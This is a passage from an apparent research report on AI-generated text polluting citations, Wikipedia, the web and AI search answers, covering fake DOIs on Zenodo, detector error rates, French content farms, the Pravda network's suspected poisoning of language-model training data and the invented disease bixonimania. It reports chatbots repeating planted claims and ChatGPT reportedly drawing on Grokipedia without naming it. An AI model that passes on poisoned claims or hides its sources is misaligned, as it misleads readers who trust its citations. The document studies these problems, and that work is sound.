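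Brzozowski and Chung then searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers from two supposed journals. Anyone with a free account can create a DOI there, according to 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*. They found 1,655 papers with real DOIs. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for her name. Neither journal has an entry in Crossref, a major registry of scholarly publications. Both have working websites that list serial numbers belonging to real journals, including a decades-old Chinese one.

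The uploaders gave the papers publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's own timestamps show that nearly all the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. These timestamps are good evidence because uploaders can't change them, just as editors can't change Wikipedia's edit history. A program that only tests whether a DOI works would accept every one of these papers.

As far as anyone knows, this loop is not complete. In May 2026, Brzozowski and Chung found none of the 1,655 Zenodo papers in Semantic Scholar and no real papers that cited them. Semantic Scholar did, however, list two papers from elsewhere by "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models often generate. Any index that collects new DOIs automatically could add the Zenodo papers later.

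### Ghosts older than chatbots

The ghost reference that Tay asked ChatGPT about had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A person may have created the reference by confusing two real publications on the same topic, and others may have copied it. Tay adds that the citing papers came from poor sources, so their dates may be wrong too. The case is therefore weak evidence about who or what invented the reference.

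Better evidence comes from the years before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found that a 2022 security paper cites a 2021 conference talk that does not appear in the conference's complete proceedings. If the 0.89% average for 2020 to 2024 is the background rate, it accounts for more than half of the 2025 rate, although some papers from 2023 and 2024 may already have involved language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of language-processing conferences, also warns that such references may come from errors in secondary sources. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, but most references that looked suspicious were ordinary mistakes or valid variants.

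Hallucinated references are still a small share of the total. At the rate for PubMed Central, a reader would have to look up about 370 references, on average, to find one. A false reference also doesn't make a paper's results false. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the NeurIPS organisers' reply to GPTZero's findings, in which they point out that an author may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The author then had a source in mind, but readers still have to work out which one.

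### Real works that do not support the claim

Most of these audits check whether a cited work exists. Tay distinguishes ghost references from citations to real works that don't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims more common and harder to detect, though they didn't measure them. A program can look up a title in a fraction of a second, but judging whether a paper supports a sentence requires reading both.

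Some academic search tools are designed to avoid ghost references. In one method that Tay describes, the model may write only the identifier of a document that the tool has retrieved, and ordinary software replaces the identifier with the stored reference, so the model cannot make up a title. The model can still attach a real identifier to a sentence that the document contradicts, and the document may be unreliable, like the preprints about bixonimania, a disease that a researcher invented as a test.

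Greenberg's network contained only real papers. Checking that each cited title exists would have found no fault with any of the 37 citations for the idea that beta amyloid appears before other damage, even though nine of them led to papers with nothing on the subject.

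## Content farms and the signals they acquire

Unlike a ghost reference, a footnote to a content farm leads to a page that exists, looks like a news report and contains the claim. In November 2026, more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia led to French-language news sites whose text was largely AI-generated. Researchers need to know how much AI text the web contains to judge how unusual such pages are, and their estimates depend on AI-text detectors.

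### How detectors err

A detector can flag text that a person wrote, which is a false positive, or miss text that a model wrote. Suppose that a share p of pages contain AI text, and that the detector flags a share s of those pages and a share f of the rest. The share it flags overall is ps + (1 − p)f, so

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a free detector called Open Pangram. It caught about 72% of AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English web pages. At those rates, if the detector flags 20% of pages, about 23% contain AI text, because the missed pages and false flags nearly cancel. If it flags 5%, fewer than 1% contain AI text, and about nine in ten flags are mistakes.

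A flag on a single page is also weaker evidence where AI text is rare. If 24% of pages contain AI text, 83% of flagged pages do, but if only 5% of pages contain it, fewer than half of flagged pages do.

An AI-text detector's false-positive rate depends on the kind of text it checks. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of one detector, Open Pangram, so that it flagged 1% of human-written English test texts. On web pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, it flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, so AI text among them can't explain the higher rates. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

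Two detectors can miss the same AI texts, just as different language models can give the same wrong answers. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. As a second detector they used Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Its false positives on old English-language pages were unrelated to Open Pangram's. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of these pages, close to the 5,422 or so expected by chance.

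### AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of text. After correcting for both kinds of detector error, they estimated that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

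The corrected figure still depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. According to the researchers' own model, Binoculars did little better than chance on web pages. The researchers used collections of test documents to estimate how much AI text Open Pangram misses, since nobody knows who wrote each page on the web. If Open Pangram catches 90% of AI text on real pages instead of 72%, flagging 20% of pages implies that the true share of AI text is 18%, not 23%.

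AI text is less common on well-connected sites. The researchers sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, and the share of pages with AI text rose from 11.6% in the most central group to 27.5% in the least central. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Favouring central sites would therefore lower the share of such pages in a training set, but it would still be more than one in nine. The most central group consists largely of platforms such as Wix and Vimeo, where every page gets the rank of the whole domain, regardless of who wrote it.

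Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) uses the same detector and archive, with 10,000 English pages drawn at random from each of 49 crawls. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives Pew's result for July 2026 as about 10%, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages a month later. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but missed pages explain only part of this gap. If a detector catches 72% of AI text and flags 10% of pages, the true share is 14% even with no false positives. The two studies probably used different thresholds or selected pages differently.

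Newer pages contain more AI text. Pew found signs of it on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. In its 2026 report *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the company Graphite estimated that nearly half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated. Dolezal and colleagues found AI text in about 35% of new English pages saved by the Internet Archive in mid-2025.

Graphite's figure for the AI-generated share of new articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026, while the AI-generated share of all pages kept rising. A level share among new articles can still raise the overall share as new pages come to outnumber old ones, but it would not by itself make that rise speed up. The growth may therefore come partly from shops, company sites and other pages that Graphite did not count as articles.

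In an audit of newspapers, Russell and colleagues found AI text in about 9% of articles, mostly in small local papers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* reports that the audit also found AI text in the opinion sections of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for both kinds of error | 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
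| Pew Research Center | 490,000 English pages | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% of all pages, July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles | Average detector score, corrected for false positives | Nearly half of new articles, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per host | Pangram 3, uncorrected | About 35%, mid-2025 |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,000 articles from 1,500 US newspapers | Pangram | About 9%, summer 2025 |

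None of these figures measures how much of the text is false. A careful shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a description counts towards Visokay and colleagues' 24%, just as a content farm does.

### AI text in Wikipedia

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Binoculars on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on articles from before March 2022. The detectors flagged just over 5% of the new articles.

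Bayer raised several objections in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, a review for The Signpost. The detectors often disagreed. The researchers had extracted the old and new articles with different software, and detectors can react to small differences in formatting. New articles may also differ from old ones that editors have polished for years, so the 1% rate might not apply to the new ones.

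The 45 articles that both detectors flagged are harder to dismiss as false positives. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of articles and their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly flag the same article less than once in 2,909 articles on average. Eight of the 45 promoted an organisation such as a restaurant or small business, and eight pushed a view on a disputed political subject. Editors or bots had already put warnings on most of the 45. Bayer also pointed out that the study did not show how much AI text remained for readers to see.

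More recent estimates are higher. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors, worked with Pangram's developer and estimated the share at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures include drafts that reviewers may never publish. The drop could reflect Wikipedia's new limits on AI writing, or AI text may have become harder to detect.

Editors also look for AI text without software. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, the share of flagged articles that are false positives rises as AI text becomes rarer. If 15% of new articles contain AI text, and a reader correctly judges about 90% of the articles with AI text and 90% of those without it, only about 61% of the articles she flags will contain it.

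Wiki Education, a US nonprofit that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, also checked whether flagged articles matched their sources. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it ran Pangram on 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them created before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles and their references.

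The staff expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information attributed to it. In most flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Zhao and colleagues had suspected that unsupported claims were more common than invented sources, and here they appeared in about ten times as many articles. The staff checked only flagged articles, however, so their result doesn't show how often beginners make the same mistake without AI.

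Pangram was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines, where it produced false positives. Wiki Education also found that some students had copied AI text from existing Wikipedia articles into their practice pages. Pangram correctly flagged that text, but the students had not generated it themselves.

The problem persists with newer models. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) describes a September 2026 discussion in which Sage Ross, Wiki Education's technology chief, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a specific claim to a specific source. Readers can't see this mismatch unless they click the footnote.

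### Thirty thousand references to French content farms

The French technology news outlet Next began investigating AI-generated news sites around the start of 2024. Its list grew from 1,000 French-language sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Some of that growth comes from more searching, including over 5,000 reports from users of its browser extension, so the list does not measure how fast the number of farms is growing. A 2025 edition of a tracker by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, listed 1,254 "unreliable AI-generated news" sites, a narrower category than Next's (cited in *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026).

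Next's journalists identify the sites by eye, not with a detector. They aim to list sites whose content is mostly AI-generated, though a December 2025 presentation that quotes Next (2025) describes the sites as "wholly or partly" generated. A site can therefore be listed even if a person wrote some of its pages.

In 2025 the outlet tested its judgement by giving Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800 sites that Wikipedia articles cited as sources. The editors found no false positives, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint article by Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France. If they checked every site correctly, the error rate for sites of that kind is probably below 0.4%. But the editors knew Next's verdict beforehand and probably relied on many of the same visible signs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind test would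 be. The list has since grown to about 25 times that length.

A comparison of Wikipedia with the longer list found more than 30,000 references and footnotes leading to 2,187 of the sites. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, repeats these figures from Next's article, so it does not independently confirm them. Wikipedia linked to one in nine of the listed sites, an average of about 14 times each.

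The count shows that content farms have acquired one of the web's most valued signals on a large scale. It leaves several other questions open:

- The cited claims may be true. A farm that rewrites news agency reports will get many facts right. Truong warns that probably nobody has reviewed the text, so it may include details that a model made up.
- The references may not be circular. To find citogenesis, someone would have to compare the date of each Wikipedia edit with the date of the page it cites.
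- An editor may have added a reference before AI wrote anything on the site. If a farm buys the domain of a defunct local newspaper, footnotes to the newspaper's old reports may now lead to the farm.
- The count doesn't show who added the references. An editor in a hurry, a farm's owner and a chatbot could all have supplied the same link.
- Without the total number of references, it gives no contamination rate.

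Checking a random sample would answer some of these questions. With 300 references, editors could estimate the share of false claims to within about six percentage points, if they verified each claim without using the listed sites. Volunteers instead planned to spend December cleaning up references to 31 of the sites, one for each day. At the average of 14 references per site, that would cover only about 430 references, though choosing the most-cited sites would cover more.

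Some of the sites also have many readers. GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) reports that 232 sites from Next's list reached 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population. GESTE is an association of French online publishers that compete with the farms for readers, but the figures come from the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google and 17% from Meta. Visitors viewed a third as many pages as they did on traditional news sites.

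The 232 sites had all appeared among the top 1,000 in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, or in recommendations from the news portal MSN. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of other sites on the list. But it shows that a farm can reach a large audience without readers seeking it out, if a recommendation system picks its pages.

### Borrowed and invented signals

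The headline of one Next investigation translates as "our job is to con Google to make money". Content farms can con Google by acquiring signals that normally take years to earn.

Someone who buys an expired domain inherits the links that other sites made to recommend the previous owner's work. In the published PageRank formula, a link farm roughly triples the weight of each inherited link. Wired reported in January 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur, Nebojša Vujinović Vujo, had bought the domain of The Hairpin, a popular women's website that had closed in 2018, and filled it with AI-generated articles. A rating that gives credit for a site's age or popularity could also credit the new owner for the previous owner's work.

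Content farms can also acquire the names of real writers. In 2024 a new owner revived The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a technology site that had closed in 2015, and put former writers' names on AI-generated articles. A reader who looked up one of these names would have found a journalist with a real career.

Other bylines name people who do not exist. In 2023 the website Futurism found that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by "Drew Ortiz", whose portrait was for sale on a site of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher said that an outside company had supplied the articles. A byline is useful because a real author can lose their reputation by being wrong, a risk that an invented author does not face. A program that only checks whether an article has an author would still treat Ortiz's byline as a sign of reliability.

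Content farms can also make a claim look independently confirmed by repeating it across sites with the same owner. Next's figures from December 2025 include 251 sites that had reached Google Discover's top 1,000, owned by only 85 publishers. If all 251 carried the same claim, a program that treated each domain as independent would count 251 independent sources when there were at most 85. There could be even fewer, since publishers can copy from one another or use the same model.

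Such sites can help carry a false story from an obscure source to politicians. In 2023 a video on a little-known YouTube channel falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists and AI-rewritten articles, turned the video into a news story. American politicians were soon mentioning yachts in debates about aid to Ukraine, although both boats were still for sale. Researchers at Clemson University traced how the story spread.

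Another tactic is for a company to publish a list that includes its own product, such as "the ten best accounting programs" with its own program ranked first. The list looks like an outsider's comparison, and naming nine real competitors makes it look better informed. If all ten companies publish such lists, they will largely agree on which ten programs belong there, even though none has tested the others' products. A search system that counts mentions would measure which companies publish lists and name each other rather than which program works best.

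Language models have also made good writing a weaker signal. According to Wiki Education, Ross observed that editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. People who wanted to promote a product on Wikipedia once had to learn its neutral tone, but now a chatbot writes in that tone for them. Ross added that even obscure articles have become targets, because chatbots quickly pick up new edits.

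### The Pravda network

Most content farms are run for advertising money, but the Pravda network spreads political claims. It consists of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

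The network's sites are awkward to use and have few readers. The American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that they might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models, and called this practice "LLM grooming". This could explain the network's volume and poor design, but a contractor paid per article might produce much the same sites.

Whatever the motive, the network has acquired signals of reliability. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to it on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found links on more than 900 other websites. Over 80% of the citations it examined treated the network as a credible source. Even the critical citations could help the network, because a formula that only counts links treats them the same as approving ones.

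Two 2025 studies seem to conflict on how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, working from two cities, and collected 416 answers, of which 5% repeated disinformation.

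Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had published, and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. Its 33% therefore measures how chatbots respond to questions designed to test them on these claims, not how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. The other study used only 13 questions, and a different set could have given a noticeably different rate.

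The studies are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, compared with 8% in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Citations are better evidence of the network's influence than repeated claims, because a chatbot could have learned the same claim from Russian state media.

Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly on narrow subjects that few reliable outlets had covered, and often warned that the claims were disputed. They concluded that the network benefits from gaps in coverage and found little evidence that it had manipulated the models. But these explanations overlap, because a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many gaps whether or not its operators intend it to. Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of retrieval by asking the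 same questions with web search switched off, using claims that had appeared only on the network's sites.

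## What AI search engines cite

The tests that linked chatbots to the Pravda network used a few questions on subjects the network covers. To learn what people see when they ask about ordinary subjects, researchers have to collect real questions, put them to AI search engines and examine the pages the answers cite.

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions on health and politics came from a public collection of questions people had asked AI search engines in spring 2025. The 280 on the environment came from users of a climate-science chatbot. A program typed each question into the engines' normal web pages, as a user would, and saved the links in the answers.

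The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and the Pangram detector flagged 3,056 of those as AI-generated, a contamination rate of 16%. The rates for each engine and topic, calculated from the paper's counts, are mostly lower because pages the researchers couldn't read are counted as unflagged.

| Engine | Health | Environment | Politics | All topics |
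|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 32% | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Gemini | 18% | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 12% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| ChatGPT | 6% | 9% | 5% | 7% |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether Gemini or Perplexity cited more pages, which could change some of those two engines' figures by up to five points, but Copilot leads either way. ChatGPT had the lowest rate of flagged pages, but it cited about 15 pages per answer, roughly twice as many as Gemini, so a user of either engine would get about one flagged page per question.

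### How far to trust the 16%

Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, and it made no mistakes. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated. If it misses the same share of AI-generated text among the cited pages and never flags human writing, the true contamination rate is about 23%.

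But people may have written some of those 105 articles. A second detector, GPTZero, missed almost as many as Pangram, and 23 articles got past both. If models had written all 105 and the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 should have got past both. Either the detectors tend to miss the same AI-generated articles, or people wrote some of the 105.

The audit can't show whether the engines cite AI text more or less often than they would by chance, because nobody measured how common it was among the pages they could have cited. Estimates of its share of English web pages in mid-2026 range from 10% (Pew) to 33% (Visokay and colleagues), so the audit's 16% could be above or below that share. The researchers also didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate. All the questions were in English, and they removed those about other countries.

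### Where the flagged pages come from

The engines cited 7,675 domains, most of them only once. Wikipedia was cited most often, with 3.6% of all citations. The flagged pages were also spread widely, over 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page.

However, a quarter of the flagged pages came from 35 domains, and on 22 of these Pangram flagged every page it checked. The domain with the most flagged pages was iere.org, with 62, and Copilot cited 55 of them in answers about the environment. Five subdomains of sustainability-directory.com had 99 between them. Another 28 came from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", so in those cases one AI system was using another's output as evidence. Blocking all 22 domains would remove only about 15% of the flagged pages.

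Pangram also flagged pages on sites that most rating systems would rate as reliable, including 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, 11 of 77 from the US government site earth.gov, and 12 of 78 from a United Nations Development Programme climate site. PubMed Central has a government web address, but its articles come from scientific journals, and their authors may have used a model to write or polish the text. A domain rating that counts every .gov page as reliable would rate these articles by who runs the archive.

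Some of these flags may be mistakes. The researchers had tested the detector on research abstracts, but not on full papers or government pages. A false-positive rate of 4% on such pages would explain all 44 flags at PubMed Central, although Pangram's developer puts the usual rate at about one in 10,000. The researchers also checked 200 flagged pages from the whole audit and found no statement that the author had used AI, which leaves the flags unconfirmed.

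### Google's AI Overviews

People who never use a chatbot still see AI answers, because Google puts its AI Overviews above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending US searches to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 14% of all searches and for 65% of those phrased as questions. The 7,583 overviews contained 61,212 citations.

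The researchers scored the cited sites on a published scale from 0 to 1, without checking for AI text. The scale combines several ratings of news domains and covered about 60% of the citations. The sites in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary links on the same page. Social media explains part of the gap, since it made up half of the ordinary links but only 14% of the overviews' citations. The overviews scored slightly lower than the first ordinary link alone, 0.74 compared with 0.78, so a reader who always clicks the top result would not have got better sources from the overview.

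Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery repeated the full-page comparison with three other ratings. The overviews also scored higher on two of them, but both come from ratings that were used to build the main scale, so they add only weak support. The third, which estimates reliability from links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The main scale also showed almost no difference on the sites this third rating covers.

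About 30% of the domains that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. These domains scored slightly higher than the others, so they were not worse sources. A high position in Google's ranking and a citation in its overviews are evidently different signals, and a site can have one without the other.

The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each against the cited pages. The model classified 89% of the claims as supported, 7.0% as not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% as contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% as claims on which the pages disagreed with each other. One overview said that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but the page it cited said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

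The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The program couldn't read social media posts, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the program read them. Health claims were supported most often, at 95%. How faithfully an overview reported its sources had little to do with their quality.

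This test counts a claim as supported if a cited page makes it, whether or not the claim is true. For example, an overview that called the Marrowick Bridge "the Widow" and cited the *Courier* would get full marks.

### An encyclopedia copied from Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes how xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Readers can only suggest corrections.

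Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles within days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Others copied Wikipedia without a notice. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India, for example, repeated Wikipedia's sentences word for word, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996". As with the bookstores, shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying here.

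Grokipedia's reference lists rarely show this origin. Wikipedia and its sister sites account for about one in 100,000 of the citations. A program that looks for copying by following references would therefore treat the two encyclopedias as independent. Grok also chose weaker sources. Grokipedia cited a site that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

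In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined Grokipedia's articles about himself. He counted 32 errors in a 5,600-word article labeled as fact-checked by Grok, though only seven looked like pure invention. A second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. One person's entries can't give an error rate for the whole encyclopedia, but few other readers could have spotted so many of these mistakes.

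### Chatbots begin to cite Grokipedia

In early 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. According to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, mostly on obscure subjects. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's web search aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, and that the answers show their sources.

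heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports instead that ChatGPT failed to name the encyclopedia as its source. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* agrees with 80 Level that there were citations. That isn't a vote of two to one, because all three outlets were retelling the same Guardian test. If ChatGPT sometimes uses Grokipedia without naming it, counts of citations will be too low.

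The Guardian chose its questions, so the nine citations in a dozen or so answers are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see Grokipedia cited. The company Profound estimated that Grokipedia accounted for 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, or at most one in 5,000, according to the marketing news site Storyboard18. The share had been rising since mid-November 2025.

A larger count came in March 2026 from Ahrefs, a company that sells data on search results. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in the company's database of AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Ahrefs chooses which prompts to track, so these are not counts of what users saw. Wikipedia had about 1,600 times as much traffic from search engines as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations, so Grokipedia got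 about 23 times as many citations relative to its search traffic.

The engines differed widely in how often they cited Grokipedia. Storyboard18 reports early counts of 8,600 Gemini answers citing it, 7,700 from Copilot, 567 AI Overviews and two answers from Perplexity. AI Overviews may have seldom cited it because they rely on ordinary search results, where its pages ranked about fortieth on average.

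These figures date quickly, and the encyclopedia has changed too. Grokipedia had grown to about six million articles by August 2026, when DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that it had apparently not updated any of them since 24 April. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. The SpaceX article still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June, although several readers had submitted the correction. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. Before then, an AI search engine that cited the SpaceX article could have passed on the outdated account without any sign that editing had stopped.

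### A citation as a new credential

A citation in an AI answer shows that the engine retrieved the page and attached it to a sentence, but readers can easily assume that the engine also compared the available sources and judged this one reliable. Most readers won't open the page to check. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

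Marketers have started to count how often AI search engines cite a site. Ahrefs sells a tool that measures a site's "AI visibility", and public relations firms use this measure to compare sites. *The 50 Websites AI Engines Cite Most in 2026* (Torossian, 2026) ranks domains this way. Such a ranking can help a company decide where to place an article if it wants AI engines to find it. It would be a misleading guide to accuracy, because Copilot's 55 citations of iere.org would make the site look like an authority on the environment.

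The signal could also start a score loop if writers link to pages they found through AI answers and the links raise those pages' rankings in later searches. The audits did not follow pages over time, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Why obscure subjects are most exposed

Suppose an engine cites eight pages per answer, and a content farm has published one page on the subject. If the engine picks at random from 400 relevant pages, it will cite the farm's page 2% of the time. If there are only ten relevant pages, it will cite the farm's page 80% of the time. Real engines don't choose at random, but a page needs less merit to be cited when it has fewer competitors. This fits what Alyukov and colleagues found about the Pravda network.

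A model can write an article on a minor official or a village bridge as easily as one on the Moon, so AI text will often make up a larger share of what exists on minor subjects than on major ones. Few readers know enough to object, as with the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Source weights offer limited protection here because they only rank the available pages. If every page about the Marrowick Bridge derives from one student's edit, the engine will still rank one of them first and cite it, unless it can decline to answer. The flagged pages were scattered over rarely cited domains, which fits this account, but Allaham and Diakopoulos did not sort their questions by how much had been written on each subject. Doing so would show whether the contamination rate rises as the number of other sources falls.

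## Experiments with planted claims and contaminated search

An experimenter can add known pages to the web, or to a private collection of pages, and follow what happens to them. This can show which page put a false claim into an AI search engine's answer, and what the engine would have cited if some of its cited pages had never existed. An audit can't show either, because it only records which pages the engine cites.

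### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text gets from the web into language models' answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she also made up a university and a researcher because she expected models to treat both as reliable. She also mentioned the disease on blogs.

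The story took two years:

1. In March 2024 a post on Medium, a blogging site, asked how many people suffered from bixonimania.
2. By April chatbots were describing the disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in Nature, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini blamed "excessive exposure to blue light".
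3. On 26 April the first preprint went online: *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, all of them fictional. It said that the disease affected about one person in 90,000.
4. On 6 May a second preprint followed, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, which described a clinical trial of blue light.
5. On 27 November the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published a study of real patients that cited the second preprint.
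6. On 30 March 2026 Cureus retracted the study. Nature described the experiment on 7 April, and the preprint server withdrew the second preprint three days later.

The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the two preprints includes an explicit statement that the entire paper was made up. *Bixonimania* mentions "fifty made-up individuals" and sorts them into skin types Q to Z, although the real scale has only six types. It credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". But the abstract of the first preprint contains no such jokes, so a person or program that read only the abstract would have seen an ordinary summary.

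The second preprint also included ghost references. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the name. A reader glancing at the list would have thought several groups were already studying the disease.

The article in Cureus was *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. Its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The preprint had said that more research on the mechanism was warranted, but Banchhor and colleagues wrote that it was underway. Greenberg found small distortions of this kind in the literature on muscle disease. The claim was a passing detail, like Guttenberg's extra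 forename, and nobody had much reason to check it because none of the study's own measurements depended on it.

The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease. The editors wrote that they no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. The article had been available for 16 months when the journal retracted it.

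### What the experiment can't separate

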